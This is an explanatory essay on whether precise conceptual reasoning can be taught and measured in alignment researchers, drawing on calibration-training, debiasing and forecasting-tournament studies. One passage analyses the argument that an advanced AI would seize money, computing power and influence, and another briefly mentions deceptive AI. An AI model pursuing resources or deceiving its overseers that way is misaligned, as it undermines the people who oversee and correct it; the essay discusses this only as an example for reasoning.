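# Can precise conceptual reasoning be taught and measured in human researchers?

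## What is precise conceptual reasoning, and what would it mean to teach or measure it?

AI alignment researchers try to make AI systems do what people intend, including systems more capable than the people overseeing them. Much of their work is experimental. They train a model, change something and look at what happens. Some of their work is closer to philosophy. They argue about what "agency" or "manipulation" should mean when a machine is involved, whether a safety method that works today would work on stronger systems, and which dangers deserve attention first. No experiment they can run now would settle these questions. Precise conceptual reasoning is the skill of making progress on such questions anyway, by forming arguments, interpreting them correctly and judging how good they are.

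Fieldbuilders, who recruit, train and fund people to enter a research field, need to know whether people can learn this skill and whether anyone can tell who has it. A programme with thirty places might have to choose among several hundred applicants, many with no record in alignment. Few studies have examined alignment researchers directly, but psychologists and education researchers have studied related skills, such as forecasting, proof-writing and analysing arguments, for decades. Much therefore depends on how well their findings apply to alignment research.

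### What makes a question conceptual

Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025), in *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, call a question conceptual, roughly, if nobody has realistic access to a true answer or a widely accepted method for reaching one, but people can still make progress by considering and debating arguments. Whether people have free will is a conceptual question under this definition. What Julius Caesar dreamt on a given night meets only the first condition, because argument doesn't help to answer it.

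A question can be extremely hard without being conceptual. One of their examples of a non-conceptual question is the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 that bears on how the prime numbers are distributed and was still open when they wrote. In November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved it with the help of Anthropic's AI model Claude. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) describes about 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language in which software can check every step of a proof, with no accompanying human-readable paper. The Lean community certified the result the next day, before anyone could explain the ideas in it. They could do this because mathematicians already agreed on what would count as an answer. Researchers also agree, though less exactly, on what would answer an empirical question. Finding out whether a chemical causes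 cancer may take decades, but toxicologists know roughly what data would settle it.

Many real questions have some parts that proof can settle and others that it can't. In designing a voting system, for example, proof can settle whether a given set of requirements is mutually inconsistent, but not whether those requirements capture what people mean by a fair vote. Even the Riemann proof had a small part of the second kind, since one of the checks Torres lists is whether the formal statement in the code matches the informal statement that mathematicians care about. That check is easy because the informal statement is already mathematics.

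In alignment, that check can be the whole difficulty. Suppose someone defines an agent as any system that steers its surroundings towards a target state. A thermostat fits this definition, so either thermostats are very simple agents or the definition is missing something, and we can't find out which by measuring thermostats.

A related problem is choosing what to measure. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) points out that nobody can safely put an advanced AI in a position to do serious harm and watch whether it does. Researchers have to study stand-ins, such as honesty. How good a stand-in honesty is for the property they care about is at least partly a conceptual question, which even a flawless experiment on honesty can't settle.

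Arguments for particular risks can leave out a premise they need. One familiar argument is that an advanced AI will try to acquire money, computing power and influence whatever its goal is, because they help with almost any goal. The conclusion doesn't follow from that premise alone, since money helps with almost any human goal too, and most people don't rob banks. The argument also needs the claim that the AI pursues its goal so single-mindedly, and can seize resources at so little risk, that doing so beats its other options. That may well be true of some systems, but it is the contested part, and a reader who misses it will misunderstand the dispute.

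A field can lack "realistic access" to answers because they come too late or because they never come. *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, counts forecasting the long-run future as a conceptual field, even though the answers will eventually arrive, too late for anyone who has to judge the work now. Philosophy, and especially ethics, never gets such answers. Carlsmith's later essay *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* points out that a person's judgment about the future can at least be graded on shorter-run forecasts, while ethics has no equivalent. So evidence from forecasting bears more directly on some alignment questions ("would this system behave badly if released?") than on others ("is this what we should mean by manipulation?").

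### The parts of the skill

"Good conceptual thinking" covers several abilities, and a person can have one without the others. Separating five of them is useful because a course or test may address only one.

One part of precise conceptual reasoning is drawing distinctions. The scoring guide that Cooper and colleagues wrote for their raters includes an example. Somebody argues that an AI able to remember everything is potentially very dangerous. A critic replies that remembering everything doesn't necessarily make an agent dangerous, and describes a harmless agent with a perfect memory. The critic may well be right, but this doesn't refute the original argument, which claimed only that such an AI is potentially dangerous.

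Finding the premise an argument needs is a different ability. Cooper and colleagues use a mock proof that moral conclusions can follow from purely factual premises. Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline; all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true; therefore Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline. The argument is valid, but the second premise has moral content, because it implies that whenever Aunt Dahlia thinks a person ought to do something, that person ought to do it. Readers may object instead that the first premise already contains an "ought", but it only reports what somebody believes, and one can accept the report while thinking the belief absurd.

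Both objections conclude that the proof fails, but only one correctly explains why. The ability to judge a criticism is the ability to tell which one. The raters who scored this pair gave the objection to the first premise almost no credit overall and the objection to the second full or nearly full marks. Under their guide, raters consider both how central the attacked claim is to the argument and how successfully the criticism attacks it. Centrality can sometimes be calculated. Suppose that, in an argument, X and Y each have an independent 50% chance of being true, and either one would establish Z. The chance of Z is then 75%. Completely refuting X lowers that chance to 50%, a loss of one third, so an attack on X alone has a centrality of about 1/3, however successful it is.

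This ability matters for measurement because it offers a way around the lack of settled answers. Cooper and colleagues hold that arguments are easier to evaluate than the conclusions they support, especially when the evaluator can see the surrounding debate. For example, nobody has settled whether utilitarianism, the theory that one should do whatever produces the most total welfare, is correct. But if its defender has explicitly limited the claim to finite cases, people on either side can see that an objection about infinite amounts of welfare is close to irrelevant. Cooper and colleagues admit that their thesis is hard to justify in theory, but they point out that philosophy textbooks mostly teach arguments rather than verdicts. How well the thesis holds up when several experts rate the same arguments is an empirical question.

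Researchers also need to know how confident to be. A researcher who finds the hidden premise in the argument about resources still has to decide how likely that premise is, and whether to base two years of work on it. Stated confidence can be compared with results when a question resolves, but conceptual questions offer no such results, so checking for consistency is a partial substitute. Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index*, test AI models by asking one copy of a model for the probability of some claim A and another copy for the probability of A and B together, which cannot coherently be higher. One could ask people the same pairs of questions. Passing proves little, since someone can be consistent and still badly wrong, but failing reveals an error.

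The final ability is choosing which question to work on. Bowkis and colleagues list steering a body of research among the tasks that are hardest to check, which involves judging whether a given direction is worth pursuing and whether the directions together are broad enough. A person could excel at the other four abilities and still spend a career on a question that doesn't matter. Short tests probably measure this ability least well, because the candidate is normally given the question.

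Carlsmith describes philosophy as drawing on capabilities that other fields also use, including the reasoning of logic and mathematics, the analytic habits of lawyers, and the calibration and humility of good forecasters. Carlsmith was writing about what to train into AI systems, but if the description is also right for people, that is a reason to look for evidence in proof courses and forecasting exercises, and to expect each to train only part of the skill.

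### Why alignment might need it

Carlsmith sorts research by how people evaluate it. They judge some work by whether a number improves, such as a model's error in predicting text. In what Carlsmith calls normal science, they ask fuzzier questions, such as whether an experiment was useful or an interpretation fits the other data, but experiments and mathematics keep correcting their opinions, and recognised experts have come to agree on a lot. Conceptual research is work that experiments and formal methods aren't enough to evaluate. People judge it by thinking and arguing, and they don't find out afterwards whether they were right.

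Carlsmith puts a fair amount of alignment work in this last group: criticising safety approaches that nobody can test yet, formalising notions like agency, spelling out how things might go wrong, and assembling the overall case that a system is safe. Carlsmith thinks the record of human judgment in such fields is pretty weak. Disagreement in philosophy and politics is widespread and persistent. Philosophers still agree to a reasonable extent on which work is good, even where they disagree about the answers, and a training or hiring programme would have to build on that limited agreement.

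The classification depends on how people check the work, not on the kind of thinking that produced it. Einstein's theory of relativity was an enormous conceptual advance, but it does not count as conceptual research here because physicists could test its predictions. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Can we safely automate alignment research?* objected that the essay underrates how much ordinary science depends on conceptual progress. That objection is somewhat encouraging for teaching, because if biologists and physicists also have to draw distinctions and look for premises, people can practise those skills in fields where they can eventually test their conclusions against evidence.

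People disagree about how much of alignment is conceptual work. *Alignment Research = Conceptual Alignment Research + Applied Alignment Research* (adamShimi, 2021) had already divided the field into these two kinds. Carlsmith reports meeting people who think conceptual work is basically the only kind that matters and people who think it is basically irrelevant. Carlsmith takes a position between them, holding that building a safe superintelligence will probably take a good deal more conceptual work, but that building an AI that can do alignment research as well as the best human experts may require a great deal of experimental work and no major conceptual advance.

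Much of the disagreement is about whether findings from current models will hold for much stronger ones. *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* lists this as an open dispute, along with the worry that research that looks good on measurable goals may do little for goals that are hard to measure. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* argues that the difficulty will come later, because people can still check most of what current models do but won't be able to once a system's actions become too complex for them to follow.

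The boundary between questions people can test and questions they can only argue over also moves. Carlsmith notes that some ideas about deceptive AI became testable as models improved. So the case for training conceptual reasoners holds even if alignment isn't mostly philosophy, as long as there are enough consequential questions at any given time that someone must decide before they can be tested.

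### What measuring and teaching would involve

Suppose a training programme asks forty applicants to write a one-page critique of the same argument and marks each critique out of 100. This is a work sample, a test in which applicants do part of the actual job.

Reliability is how far a measure gives the same result when somebody repeats it or another rater applies it. If two markers put the forty critiques in quite different orders, the marks depend more on the marker than on the applicant. Researchers report agreement between raters in several ways, which can lead to different conclusions. If one marker gives everybody exactly ten points less than the other, the correlation between them is a perfect 1, but their average difference is 10 points. For yes-or-no decisions the usual figure is kappa, which corrects for agreement expected by chance. If two markers each admit half the applicants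 by coin toss, they would agree 50% of the time. If they actually agree 80% of the time, kappa is 0.6, because their agreement exceeds chance by 30 of a possible 50 percentage points.

Two markers can agree completely while both reward elegant prose instead of precise reasoning. Predictive validity is the correlation between a measure taken now and the later performance it is meant to predict, which here might be the quality of each applicant's research three years later. Correlations are easy to overinterpret. If both sets of scores follow a bell curve and correlate at 0.5, an applicant in the top half on the test has about a 67% chance of being in the top half on research quality. At 0.3 the chance is about 60%, compared with 50% if the test predicted nothing.

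Two things make such correlations come out lower than the true relationship. One is unreliability, and there is a formula for it:

$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}} \times \sqrt{\text{reliability of test} \times \text{reliability of outcome}}$$

If the test and the later rating of research quality each have a reliability of 0.5, even a perfect underlying relationship shows up as a correlation of only 0.5. Alignment has this problem with both measures, since ratings of conceptual research are themselves contestable. Range restriction also weakens the correlation when a study covers only people already selected for ability. Suppose the test correlates at 0.5 with later performance among all applicants, and the programme admits people by their test scores, which halves the spread of scores among those admitted. The correlation within that group drops to about 0.28. A programme that looks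 only at its own fellows can therefore easily conclude, wrongly, that its entrance test is nearly useless.

Researchers compare courses that use different tests by expressing each course's gain as an effect size, measured in standard deviations. The standard deviation is the usual measure of how widely scores spread. If trained students average 75, untrained students average 70 and the standard deviation is 10, the effect size is 0.5. The average trained student then scores higher than about 69% of the untrained ones.

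The five-point gap could reflect a treatment effect, a selection effect, or both. A treatment effect is the change that the training caused. A selection effect is a difference that exists because different people chose the training or were chosen for it. If those who took the course already averaged 74 before it began, and the others 70, four of the five points were there from the start. Even the remaining point may not be due to the course, since people who sign up for a course in argument may be the sort who would have improved anyway. Random assignment is the cleanest remedy, because when a lottery decides who takes the course, the two groups should differ only by luck and by the teaching.

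Even a real gain may be limited to the exercise that students practised. Transfer is improvement on tasks they did not practise. Students who have learned to find missing premises in newspaper editorials might also find them in court judgments, which is near transfer. Noticing a missing premise in their own research plan two years later, without being prompted, would be far transfer. Alignment researchers need far transfer because they will face questions that no course could have rehearsed.

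Confidence has its own measures. Calibration is the match between stated confidence and the share of answers that turn out right. About 70% of the statements that a well-calibrated person gives 70% confidence are true. The Brier score grades each probability forecast by squaring the difference between the forecast and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't, while a forecast of 50% scores 0.25 either way.

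The Brier score reflects both knowledge of the subject and knowledge of one's own limits. Someone who picks the right side of yes-or-no questions 80% of the time, but always claims certainty, gets an average score of 0.20. Claiming 80% confidence instead improves it to 0.16, with no new knowledge of the questions. Cooper and colleagues found the same effect when they used squared error to score AI models as judges of arguments. Models scored better by shrinking their ratings towards the middle, and only a few did better than a rule that gives every argument the average mark. So when a course improves people's Brier scores, it may have taught them to understand the questions better, or merely to hedge well, which is useful but doesn't help them find a hidden premise.

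Anyone who wants to spend money on this skill therefore needs to know whether training causes an improvement that transfers to questions people have not practised, and whether the available measures agree with each other and predict good work. The answers could easily differ. The money is better spent on selecting people if courses do little but some test predicts good work, whereas selection matters less if courses work on nearly everyone. But the measures have to be at least partly sound before anyone can tell whether training works, because researchers can only show a gain on something they can measure.

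## When does practice improve judgment, and do calibration exercises carry over?

People get better at some kinds of judgment with years of practice, but at others they mostly become more confident. Daniel Kahneman spent much of his career documenting errors of intuition, while Gary Klein studied people whose intuitions work well, such as fire commanders. When they wrote *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they expected to disagree about when experience produces skill, but found that they largely agreed.

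They name two conditions. The situation has to contain reliable cues to what will happen, and people need long practice with rapid, unequivocal feedback. Nurses in neonatal intensive care have both, because infected babies show signs of illness and the nurses soon find out whether a baby was ill. Some can tell that a baby is developing a life-threatening infection before the blood test comes back positive. At first they couldn't explain how, but researchers who questioned them about particular cases drew out a set of cues, a few of which were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults.

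Weather forecasters who give a 70% chance of rain tomorrow will know the answer tomorrow, and they are well calibrated about rain. But in a study by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, experts who made long-range political forecasts did no better than untrained newspaper readers. Kahneman and Klein, who cite the study, think the main reason is that large historical developments are too complex for anyone to foresee. Slow and ambiguous feedback then keeps the experts from noticing how poor their forecasts are.

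People can also learn the wrong lesson from prompt feedback. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early 20th-century physician who often had hunches about which patients on the ward were about to develop typhoid. The physician checked each hunch by feeling the patient's tongue, without washing hands in between, and the hunches kept coming true because the checks spread the disease. Similarly, a senior researcher who predicts that an idea will flourish, and then steers students and money towards it, may see the prediction confirmed because of that support.

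People can't tell from how certain they feel whether practice has made their judgment reliable. As a young army psychologist, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training and felt sure he knew how each would turn out. Statistics from the training school showed that his assessments predicted almost nothing, but he still felt certain. Professionals can also be skilled at some parts of their job and not others. Auditors who are good with hard figures such as unpaid invoices may be much worse at noticing signs of fraud.

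These conditions apply to intuition, meaning judgments people make before they have an argument for them. A conceptual researcher can write down an argument and check it line by line, which a fire commander can't do during a fire. But researchers still use intuition to decide which lines to doubt and which objections are worth a week's work, and those intuitions need feedback as much as a nurse's do.

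### What a calibration exercise teaches

A calibration exercise gives quick, clear feedback, but only on how much confidence to state. In the usual version, each question has two possible answers, as in "Which city has more people, Las Vegas or Miami?" The participant picks one and writes down the probability that the choice is right, from 50% for a pure guess to 100% for certainty. After a few hundred questions, the trainer groups the answers by stated confidence and shows the participant how many in each group were right. The table shows invented results for one person after 200 questions.

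| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Share right | Confidence minus share right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 40 | 22 | 55% | −5 points |
| 60% | 30 | 18 | 60% | 0 |
| 70% | 30 | 18 | 60% | +10 |
| 80% | 40 | 26 | 65% | +15 |
| 90% | 20 | 15 | 75% | +15 |
| 100% | 40 | 34 | 85% | +15 |
| All | 200 | 133 | 66.5% | +8 |

This person's average confidence was 74.5%, 8 points too high. The obvious remedy is to write 85% when feeling certain, 65% when feeling 80% sure, and so on down the table. If the next 200 questions are just like these, this relabelling removes the miscalibration completely.

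Correcting overconfidence does much less for accuracy. The person still gets 67 questions wrong and has no better idea which ones. The Brier score improves only from about 0.225 to 0.211, still not far below the 0.25 for answering "50%" to every question. Nearly all the remaining error comes from poor discrimination, which means the person's confidence does little to separate right answers from wrong ones. *Training to Improve Calibration and Discrimination* (Stone and Opel, 2000) measured calibration and discrimination separately for this reason, and found that feedback on people's own performance reduced their overconfidence.

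*Training for calibration* (Lichtenstein and Fischhoff, 1980) is the classic test of this kind of training. Participants made 200 judgments in each of 11 sessions and received detailed feedback after every session. They improved considerably, but almost all of the improvement came after the first round of feedback. A second experiment with three sessions produced the same pattern. About a third of the participants already used probabilities well on some tasks before training. The gain carried over modestly to several related probability tasks and not at all to two others.

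If people had learned to relabel, one would expect their learning to come in one step and then stop. A retest of some of the trainees supports this reading. In *How Well Do Probability Experts Assess Probabilities?* (Lichtenstein and Fischhoff, 1980), 15 trainees answered 500 general-knowledge questions between three months and a year after their training. Twelve untrained people answered the same questions, as did eight researchers and assistants, including Lichtenstein and Fischhoff, who had studied overconfidence in others.

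The trainees had kept their advantage. The measure was the average squared gap between confidence and the share of answers that were right, so lower is better. The person in the table would score 0.013. Untrained people averaged 0.012 and trainees 0.0055. The experts scored 0.010, only slightly better than the untrained group, because they had overcorrected and were all underconfident.

Lichtenstein and Fischhoff then split the questions into hard and easy ones. If someone gets 20 percentage points more of the easy questions right than of the hard ones, their average confidence should also be 20 points higher on the easy ones. Confidence rose by 60% of the amount it should have for the experts, but by only 37% for the untrained group and 30% for the trainees. So training hadn't helped people tell hard questions from easy ones. It had lowered their confidence on all the questions, which suited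 this test because it happened to be about as hard as the tests they had trained on. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff themselves raise the possibility that the trainees were just lucky in the test they got, and not better calibrated in general.

People who practice on a quiz about city populations may learn to lower their confidence by ten percentage points. This habit improves their calibration on new questions that are as deceptive as the quiz questions, but worsens it on easier ones. Nobody knows in advance how hard a conceptual question, such as one about the nature of agency, is compared with the quiz, so nobody can tell whether the habit will help.

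### How far the gain travels

If people learn to adjust their numbers, the adjustment should carry over to new tasks that call for the same correction and fail or backfire on tasks that don't. Recent work with intelligence analysts fits this prediction well. In *The effect of calibration training on the calibration of intelligence analysts' judgments* (2024), Kelly and Mandel put 70 Canadian analysts through a commercial online course of three to four hours. Before and after the course, the analysts judged true-or-false statements about city populations and gave ranges they were 90% sure contained the right figure.

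The analysts' ranges were too narrow before the course and better calibrated after it. On the true-or-false statements, the analysts were already underconfident, and the course made them more so. The people who improved most on one task were not the ones who improved most on the other. Kelly and Mandel conclude that the course made analysts less confident in general but no better at monitoring what they knew. The study had no untrained comparison group, but it is hard to see how repetition alone would improve calibration on one task and worsen it on the other.

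Gains from calibration training can fail to carry over to a new subject even when the question format stays the same. Babadimas, Boras and colleagues (2019), in *Transferability of calibration training between knowledge domains*, asked 54 current and recent petroleum engineering students for ranges they were 80% sure contained the true value. One group received individual feedback on their general-knowledge answers, after which the share of their general-knowledge ranges that contained the true value rose from 42% to 59%. On petroleum engineering questions, their share was about 50%, almost the same as for students who had received no feedback.

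So the training didn't transfer when the trained group was compared with the other students, but about half of the gain did when the group was compared with its own starting point. The comparison with other students is normally more trustworthy, but 72% of those students had already learned about calibration before the experiment, against 40% of the trained group, which may have hidden some transfer. Babadimas and colleagues suggest that students didn't realise that a lesson from trivia applied to their own field.

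Professionals show the same gap on a larger scale. Weather forecasters, who are very well calibrated about rain, are overconfident when they answer general-knowledge questions. The only account from someone close to alignment research comes from Raymond Arnold, who runs workshops on planning and reasoning. Arnold got good at a calibration game within a couple of hours, but found that the skill didn't transfer very well to predictions about topics Arnold cared about. This is one person's impression, without scores, but it matches Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's finding that people learned the skill quickly and transferred little of it.

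Other techniques are meant to change how people arrive at an answer. Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980), in *Reasons for Confidence*, had people list reasons for and against each possible answer before choosing one. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff describe the approach as moderately successful at reducing overconfidence. Kahneman and Klein recommend the premortem, in which a team imagines that its plan has failed disastrously and each member takes two minutes to write down why. Both techniques suit conceptual work because people can use them without knowing the right answer. But the evidence is mixed. Kelly and Mandel, whose own course included a premortem, note that prompting people to consider alternatives to their best guess has not received much support.

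### Games that teach people to avoid biases

Debiasing training targets specific reasoning errors, including confirmation bias. Conceptual researchers worry about a similar failing, in which people look for evidence that supports what they already believe and interpret ambiguous evidence as support too.

*Debiasing Decisions* (Morewedge, Yoon and colleagues, 2015) tested two ways of teaching people about such biases. Participants were randomly assigned either to watch a half-hour video that explained three biases and suggested ways to counter them, or to spend about an hour on a detective game that elicited the same biases, gave players feedback on how badly they had done, and provided practice problems. They took tests of bias before the training, straight after it, and 8 weeks later. A second experiment covered three different biases, with the final test after 12 weeks.

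| Reduction in overall bias, in standard deviations | Straight after | At follow-up |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First experiment, game | 1.68 | 1.11 (8 weeks) |
| First experiment, video | 0.69 | 0.66 (8 weeks) |
| Second experiment, game | 1.74 | 1.16 (12 weeks) |
| Second experiment, video | 1.75 | 1.07 (12 weeks) |

These are very large effects for an hour's teaching. For confirmation bias, the game's effect was 1.09 immediately afterwards and 0.58 after eight weeks. The test covered six forms of that bias. The game taught only three, but players also improved on the other three (0.79 immediately afterwards and 0.65 at follow-up). The video was better than the game at teaching people to recognise and name biases, at least on the day, but in the first experiment the game did more to stop people committing them. Testing whether students can define confirmation bias may therefore be less useful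 than testing whether they avoid it.

Every participant had some training, so the figures in the table compare the same people before and after it, without an untrained group. Some of the gain may come from seeing similar questions a second time or from knowing what the tests measured. Assigning people to the game or the video by lottery rules out these explanations only for the difference between the two, and that difference could also reflect the game lasting twice as long.

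Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge (2019) ran a harder test in *Debiasing Training Transfers to Improve Decision Making in the Field*. They examined whether the lesson holds up among graduate business students in Paris when nobody mentions bias. The students signed up for sessions of the detective game and, in one of their ordinary courses, worked through a case that nobody linked to the game. In the case, the head of a motor-racing team must decide whether to race despite a risk of engine failure. A graph of the temperatures at which engines failed looks inconclusive by itself. Students can see that the engine will almost certainly fail in that day's cold only if they compare this graph with a second one, of races without failures. The case is modelled on the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger.

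Of the 182 students who had already played the game, 58.8% made the wrong choice and raced, compared with 72.2% of the 108 who hadn't yet played. These percentages make the trained students about 19% less likely to race, not "29% less likely" as in the accepted manuscript. The trained students had played 18 days earlier on average. Among those who had played more than six weeks earlier, 63.2% raced, compared with 56.8% of those who had played within 11 days, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

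Students chose their own session times, so the two groups may have differed from the start. The trained students scored higher on a short test of whether people check their first answer, though the game might have caused that. Sellier and colleagues adjusted for grades and test scores, and also looked only at students who played within a day or so of the case. The difference on the case remained, and it was larger in that group of 50, so selection probably doesn't explain all of it.

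The game may have made people more cautious without improving their reasoning, because withdrawing from the race was both the cautious choice and the right one. Sellier and colleagues checked whether lower confidence could explain the result, and the effect of training barely held up. But confidence in a decision is different from reluctance to take risks. In their written answers, trained students paid no more attention than untrained students to temperature, the evidence that settles the case. They gave fewer arguments for racing (an average of 1.45, compared with 2.07), while the increase in arguments against it (1.23, compared with 1.08) was small enough to be due to chance. A second case in which racing was the right choice would help distinguish caution from better reasoning.

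PsyPost's *Rewiring decision making* acknowledges that this is a single field experiment that needs replication. The experiment is still the best evidence here that a short course can affect a decision in an unfamiliar setting without a reminder. The students' gain was least clear in finding objections, the skill one would most like to improve for conceptual work.

### Longer training, and transfer in general

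A graduate degree provides much more training. Morewedge and colleagues, who are otherwise cautious about earlier training research, accept that statistics courses and graduate study in subjects such as psychology and medicine seem to improve people's reasoning about everyday problems. The best-known evidence is *The Effects of Graduate Training on Reasoning* (1988), in which Lehman, Lempert and Nisbett compared students of psychology, medicine, law and chemistry. They used everyday problems to test whether students could judge what a small sample can show, notice when a supposed cause occurs alongside another possible cause, and work out what follows from an "if … then" statement.

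Psychology and medical students improved greatly on the problems about samples and causes. Psychology, medical and law students all improved at reasoning about "if … then" statements. Chemistry students didn't improve on any of these problems. Chemists are about as able as lawyers, so the most likely explanation is that students improved at the kinds of reasoning their subject required them to use repeatedly. But the students weren't randomly assigned to their subjects, so selection may explain part of the difference.

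These results are compatible with the pessimistic general literature on far transfer, which concerns a different kind of training. *Near and Far Transfer in Cognitive Training* (2019), by Sala, Aksayli and colleagues, combined earlier meta-analyses (statistical summaries of many studies) of working-memory exercises, video games, music and chess. Working-memory practice helped people with other memory tasks. Across all the programmes, however, the benefit to distant abilities such as reasoning was zero once the researchers had corrected for placebo effects and for journals' tendency to publish positive results. Such programmes try to strengthen the mind in general, whereas a statistics course teaches a specific rule that students can apply outside the classroom.

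People who have learned a rule still have to notice when it applies, and training often fails at this step. Morewedge and colleagues attribute many failures of transfer to people not recognising that an unfamiliar problem has the same structure as the ones they practised on. Physicians, for example, change their preferred treatment when the same odds appear as survival rates instead of death rates, just as untrained patients do. A course in conceptual reasoning would probably do better to teach a few definite checks and have students practise them on very different subjects than to set hundreds of similar exercises. One such check is to ask what an argument needs besides its stated premises.

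### Where conceptual work offers feedback

Some parts of conceptual work come close to meeting Kahneman and Klein's conditions. If somebody defines an agent so broadly that a thermostat qualifies, a colleague can point this out within a minute, and the person who proposed the definition will usually see the problem at once. Recognising a right answer is often much easier than finding it. Kahneman and Klein mention chess grandmasters who could not find Garry Kasparov's moves but could recognise their strength when led through them. A teacher can therefore give students arguments with a known flaw, have them look for the missing premise or blurred distinction, and show them the answer straight away. Students could do dozens of these exercises in a week.

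The feedback is weaker when the flaw wasn't planted. In a live dispute about whether an objection succeeds, a researcher's only feedback is other people's opinions. Those may come quickly, but they are clear feedback only to the extent that competent people agree, and a group that shares a mistake will reward its members for repeating it.

Researchers can check only some of their confidence judgments against outcomes. They can predict whether an experiment will show a certain effect by March, as competitors in forecasting tournaments predict political events, and see in March whether they were right. Their deeper judgments mostly never resolve, or resolve together. If a researcher makes ten claims that all depend on one premise, and reasonably gives the premise, and so each claim, a 70% chance, the researcher will be right about all ten or wrong about all ten, so the share that are correct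 can't be 70%. *A Subjectivist View of Calibration* (Kadane and Lichtenstein, 1982) shows that people who don't learn the outcomes as they go along should expect to be well calibrated on a set of interchangeable events only if they regard the events as independent. It suggests that efforts to train people in calibration "may be misplaced". For views about AI that rest on a few shared assumptions, a poor calibration record might reflect one wrong assumption and be weak evidence of how well someone reasons.

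Researchers get the least feedback on their choice of what to work on. Whether a research direction was worth pursuing may become clear only after years, if ever, and by then the researcher's own advocacy may have influenced how it is judged. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's trainees made 2,200 judgments in eleven sessions and received feedback on all of them, whereas a researcher might choose five or six major directions in a career.

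## What did forecasting tournaments show about training?

Forecasting tournament questions are harder than quiz questions about city populations and closer to real work, but their answers are still known within months. From 2011 to 2015 IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, ran a tournament in which five university-based groups competed to predict world events. The Good Judgment Project, led by Barbara Mellers and Philip Tetlock, won every year. Tetlock had earlier shown that experts' long-range political forecasts were poor. He and Mellers randomly assigned their volunteers to different kinds of training, so the project was also a large experiment on whether a short course improves judgment.

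### How the project worked

*Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) describes the first two years of the tournament. The researchers recruited volunteers through professional societies, research centres, alumni associations and science blogs. Volunteers needed at least a bachelor's degree and had to complete about two hours of psychological and political tests. Their average age was 36, 83% were men and almost two thirds had some postgraduate training. They were probably closer, at least in education, to applicants for a research fellowship than to the undergraduates in most psychology experiments.

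A typical question was whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office as Italy's prime minister before 1 January 2012. Each question had a deadline and wording exact enough for the organisers to declare an outcome. Questions stayed open for 102 days on average. Forecasters chose which ones to answer and could revise their probabilities as often as they liked.

The project used the original version of the Brier score, which adds the squared error on "yes" to the squared error on "no". This is twice the score from the simpler version, which counts only one of those errors, so scores run from 0 to 2 and a forecast of 50% scores 0.5. The researchers averaged each person's score over every day a forecast stood. They paid everyone who answered enough questions the same amount, regardless of accuracy.

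In the first year the researchers randomly divided 1,593 forecasters among nine groups. Three groups had no training, three learned to think through scenarios, and three learned to reason with probabilities. For each kind of training, and for no training, one group worked alone, one worked alone but could see the spread of other people's forecasts, and one worked in teams of up to 25 that shared news and argued on a website. In the second year the researchers compared probability training with no training, and working alone with working in smaller teams. They also put the 60 most accurate forecasters from the first year, whom they called superforecasters, into five elite teams.

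### What the module taught

The training took about 45 minutes in the first year and never more than an hour. By the third year it had grown into ten principles with the acronym CHAMPS KNOW, listed in *Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016). The first six concern reasoning with probabilities and the last four concern politics.

The table below shows how they might apply to one question from the first year. On 1 September 2011 the project asked whether a confrontation involving government forces in the South or East China Sea would turn lethal by 31 December. The full list didn't exist yet, so the right-hand column is only an illustration.

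| Principle | Applied to the question |
| --- | --- |
| Comparison classes | Find out how often such clashes turned lethal in earlier four-month periods: about 20% of the time |
| Hunt for the right information | Look for reports of patrols and fishing disputes, not general commentary on China |
| Adjust and update forecasts when appropriate | Lower the forecast as quiet weeks pass, and raise it if clashes multiply |
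| Mathematical and statistical models | Calculate how fast the forecast should fall |
| Post-mortem analysis | Once the question closes, look for errors in the reasoning |
| Select the right questions to answer | Decide whether more reading is likely to improve on the 20% |
| Know the power players and their preferences | Ask whether any government in the region wants a fight |
| Norms and protocols of institutions | Find out how coast guards usually treat crews they catch fishing illegally |
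| Other perspectives should inform forecasts | Consider how the dispute looks from each capital |
| Wildcards, accidents and black swans | Leave some probability for a death that nobody planned |

If a death is equally likely on any day, a 20% chance over four months falls to about 11% at the start of November and about 4% by 11 December, with no death so far. The best forecasters roughly followed this pattern, starting near 20% and gradually lowering their estimates. On 11 December, a Chinese fisherman caught fishing illegally in South Korean waters stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death. Someone who had followed the calculation exactly would have scored about 1.55 (lower is better), far worse than the 0.5 for answering "50%" throughout. Trained teams averaged 1.44, worse than the 1.31 for untrained people working alone.

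A 20% forecast can be good even if the event happens, since events with a 20% chance happen one time in five. A single outcome is a very poor test of a forecaster, so the researchers needed many questions to detect the effect of an hour's training.

### The size of the effect

Chang and colleagues analysed all four years, counting only people who had answered more than 30 questions in the year. Trained forecasters were more accurate in every year.

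| Year | Average score, untrained (people) | Average score, trained (people) | Improvement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1, probability training | 0.42 (152) | 0.38 (119) | 10% |
| 1, scenario training | 0.42 (152) | 0.38 (113) | 11% |
| 2 | 0.39 (194) | 0.34 (205) | 12% |
| 3 | 0.34 (116) | 0.32 (97) | 6% |
| 4 | 0.38 (131) | 0.35 (102) | 7% |

The paper's summary gives the range as 6 to 11%, which leaves out the second year's 12%. Its main text also swaps the two groups' results for the fourth year, so the figures here come from its table.

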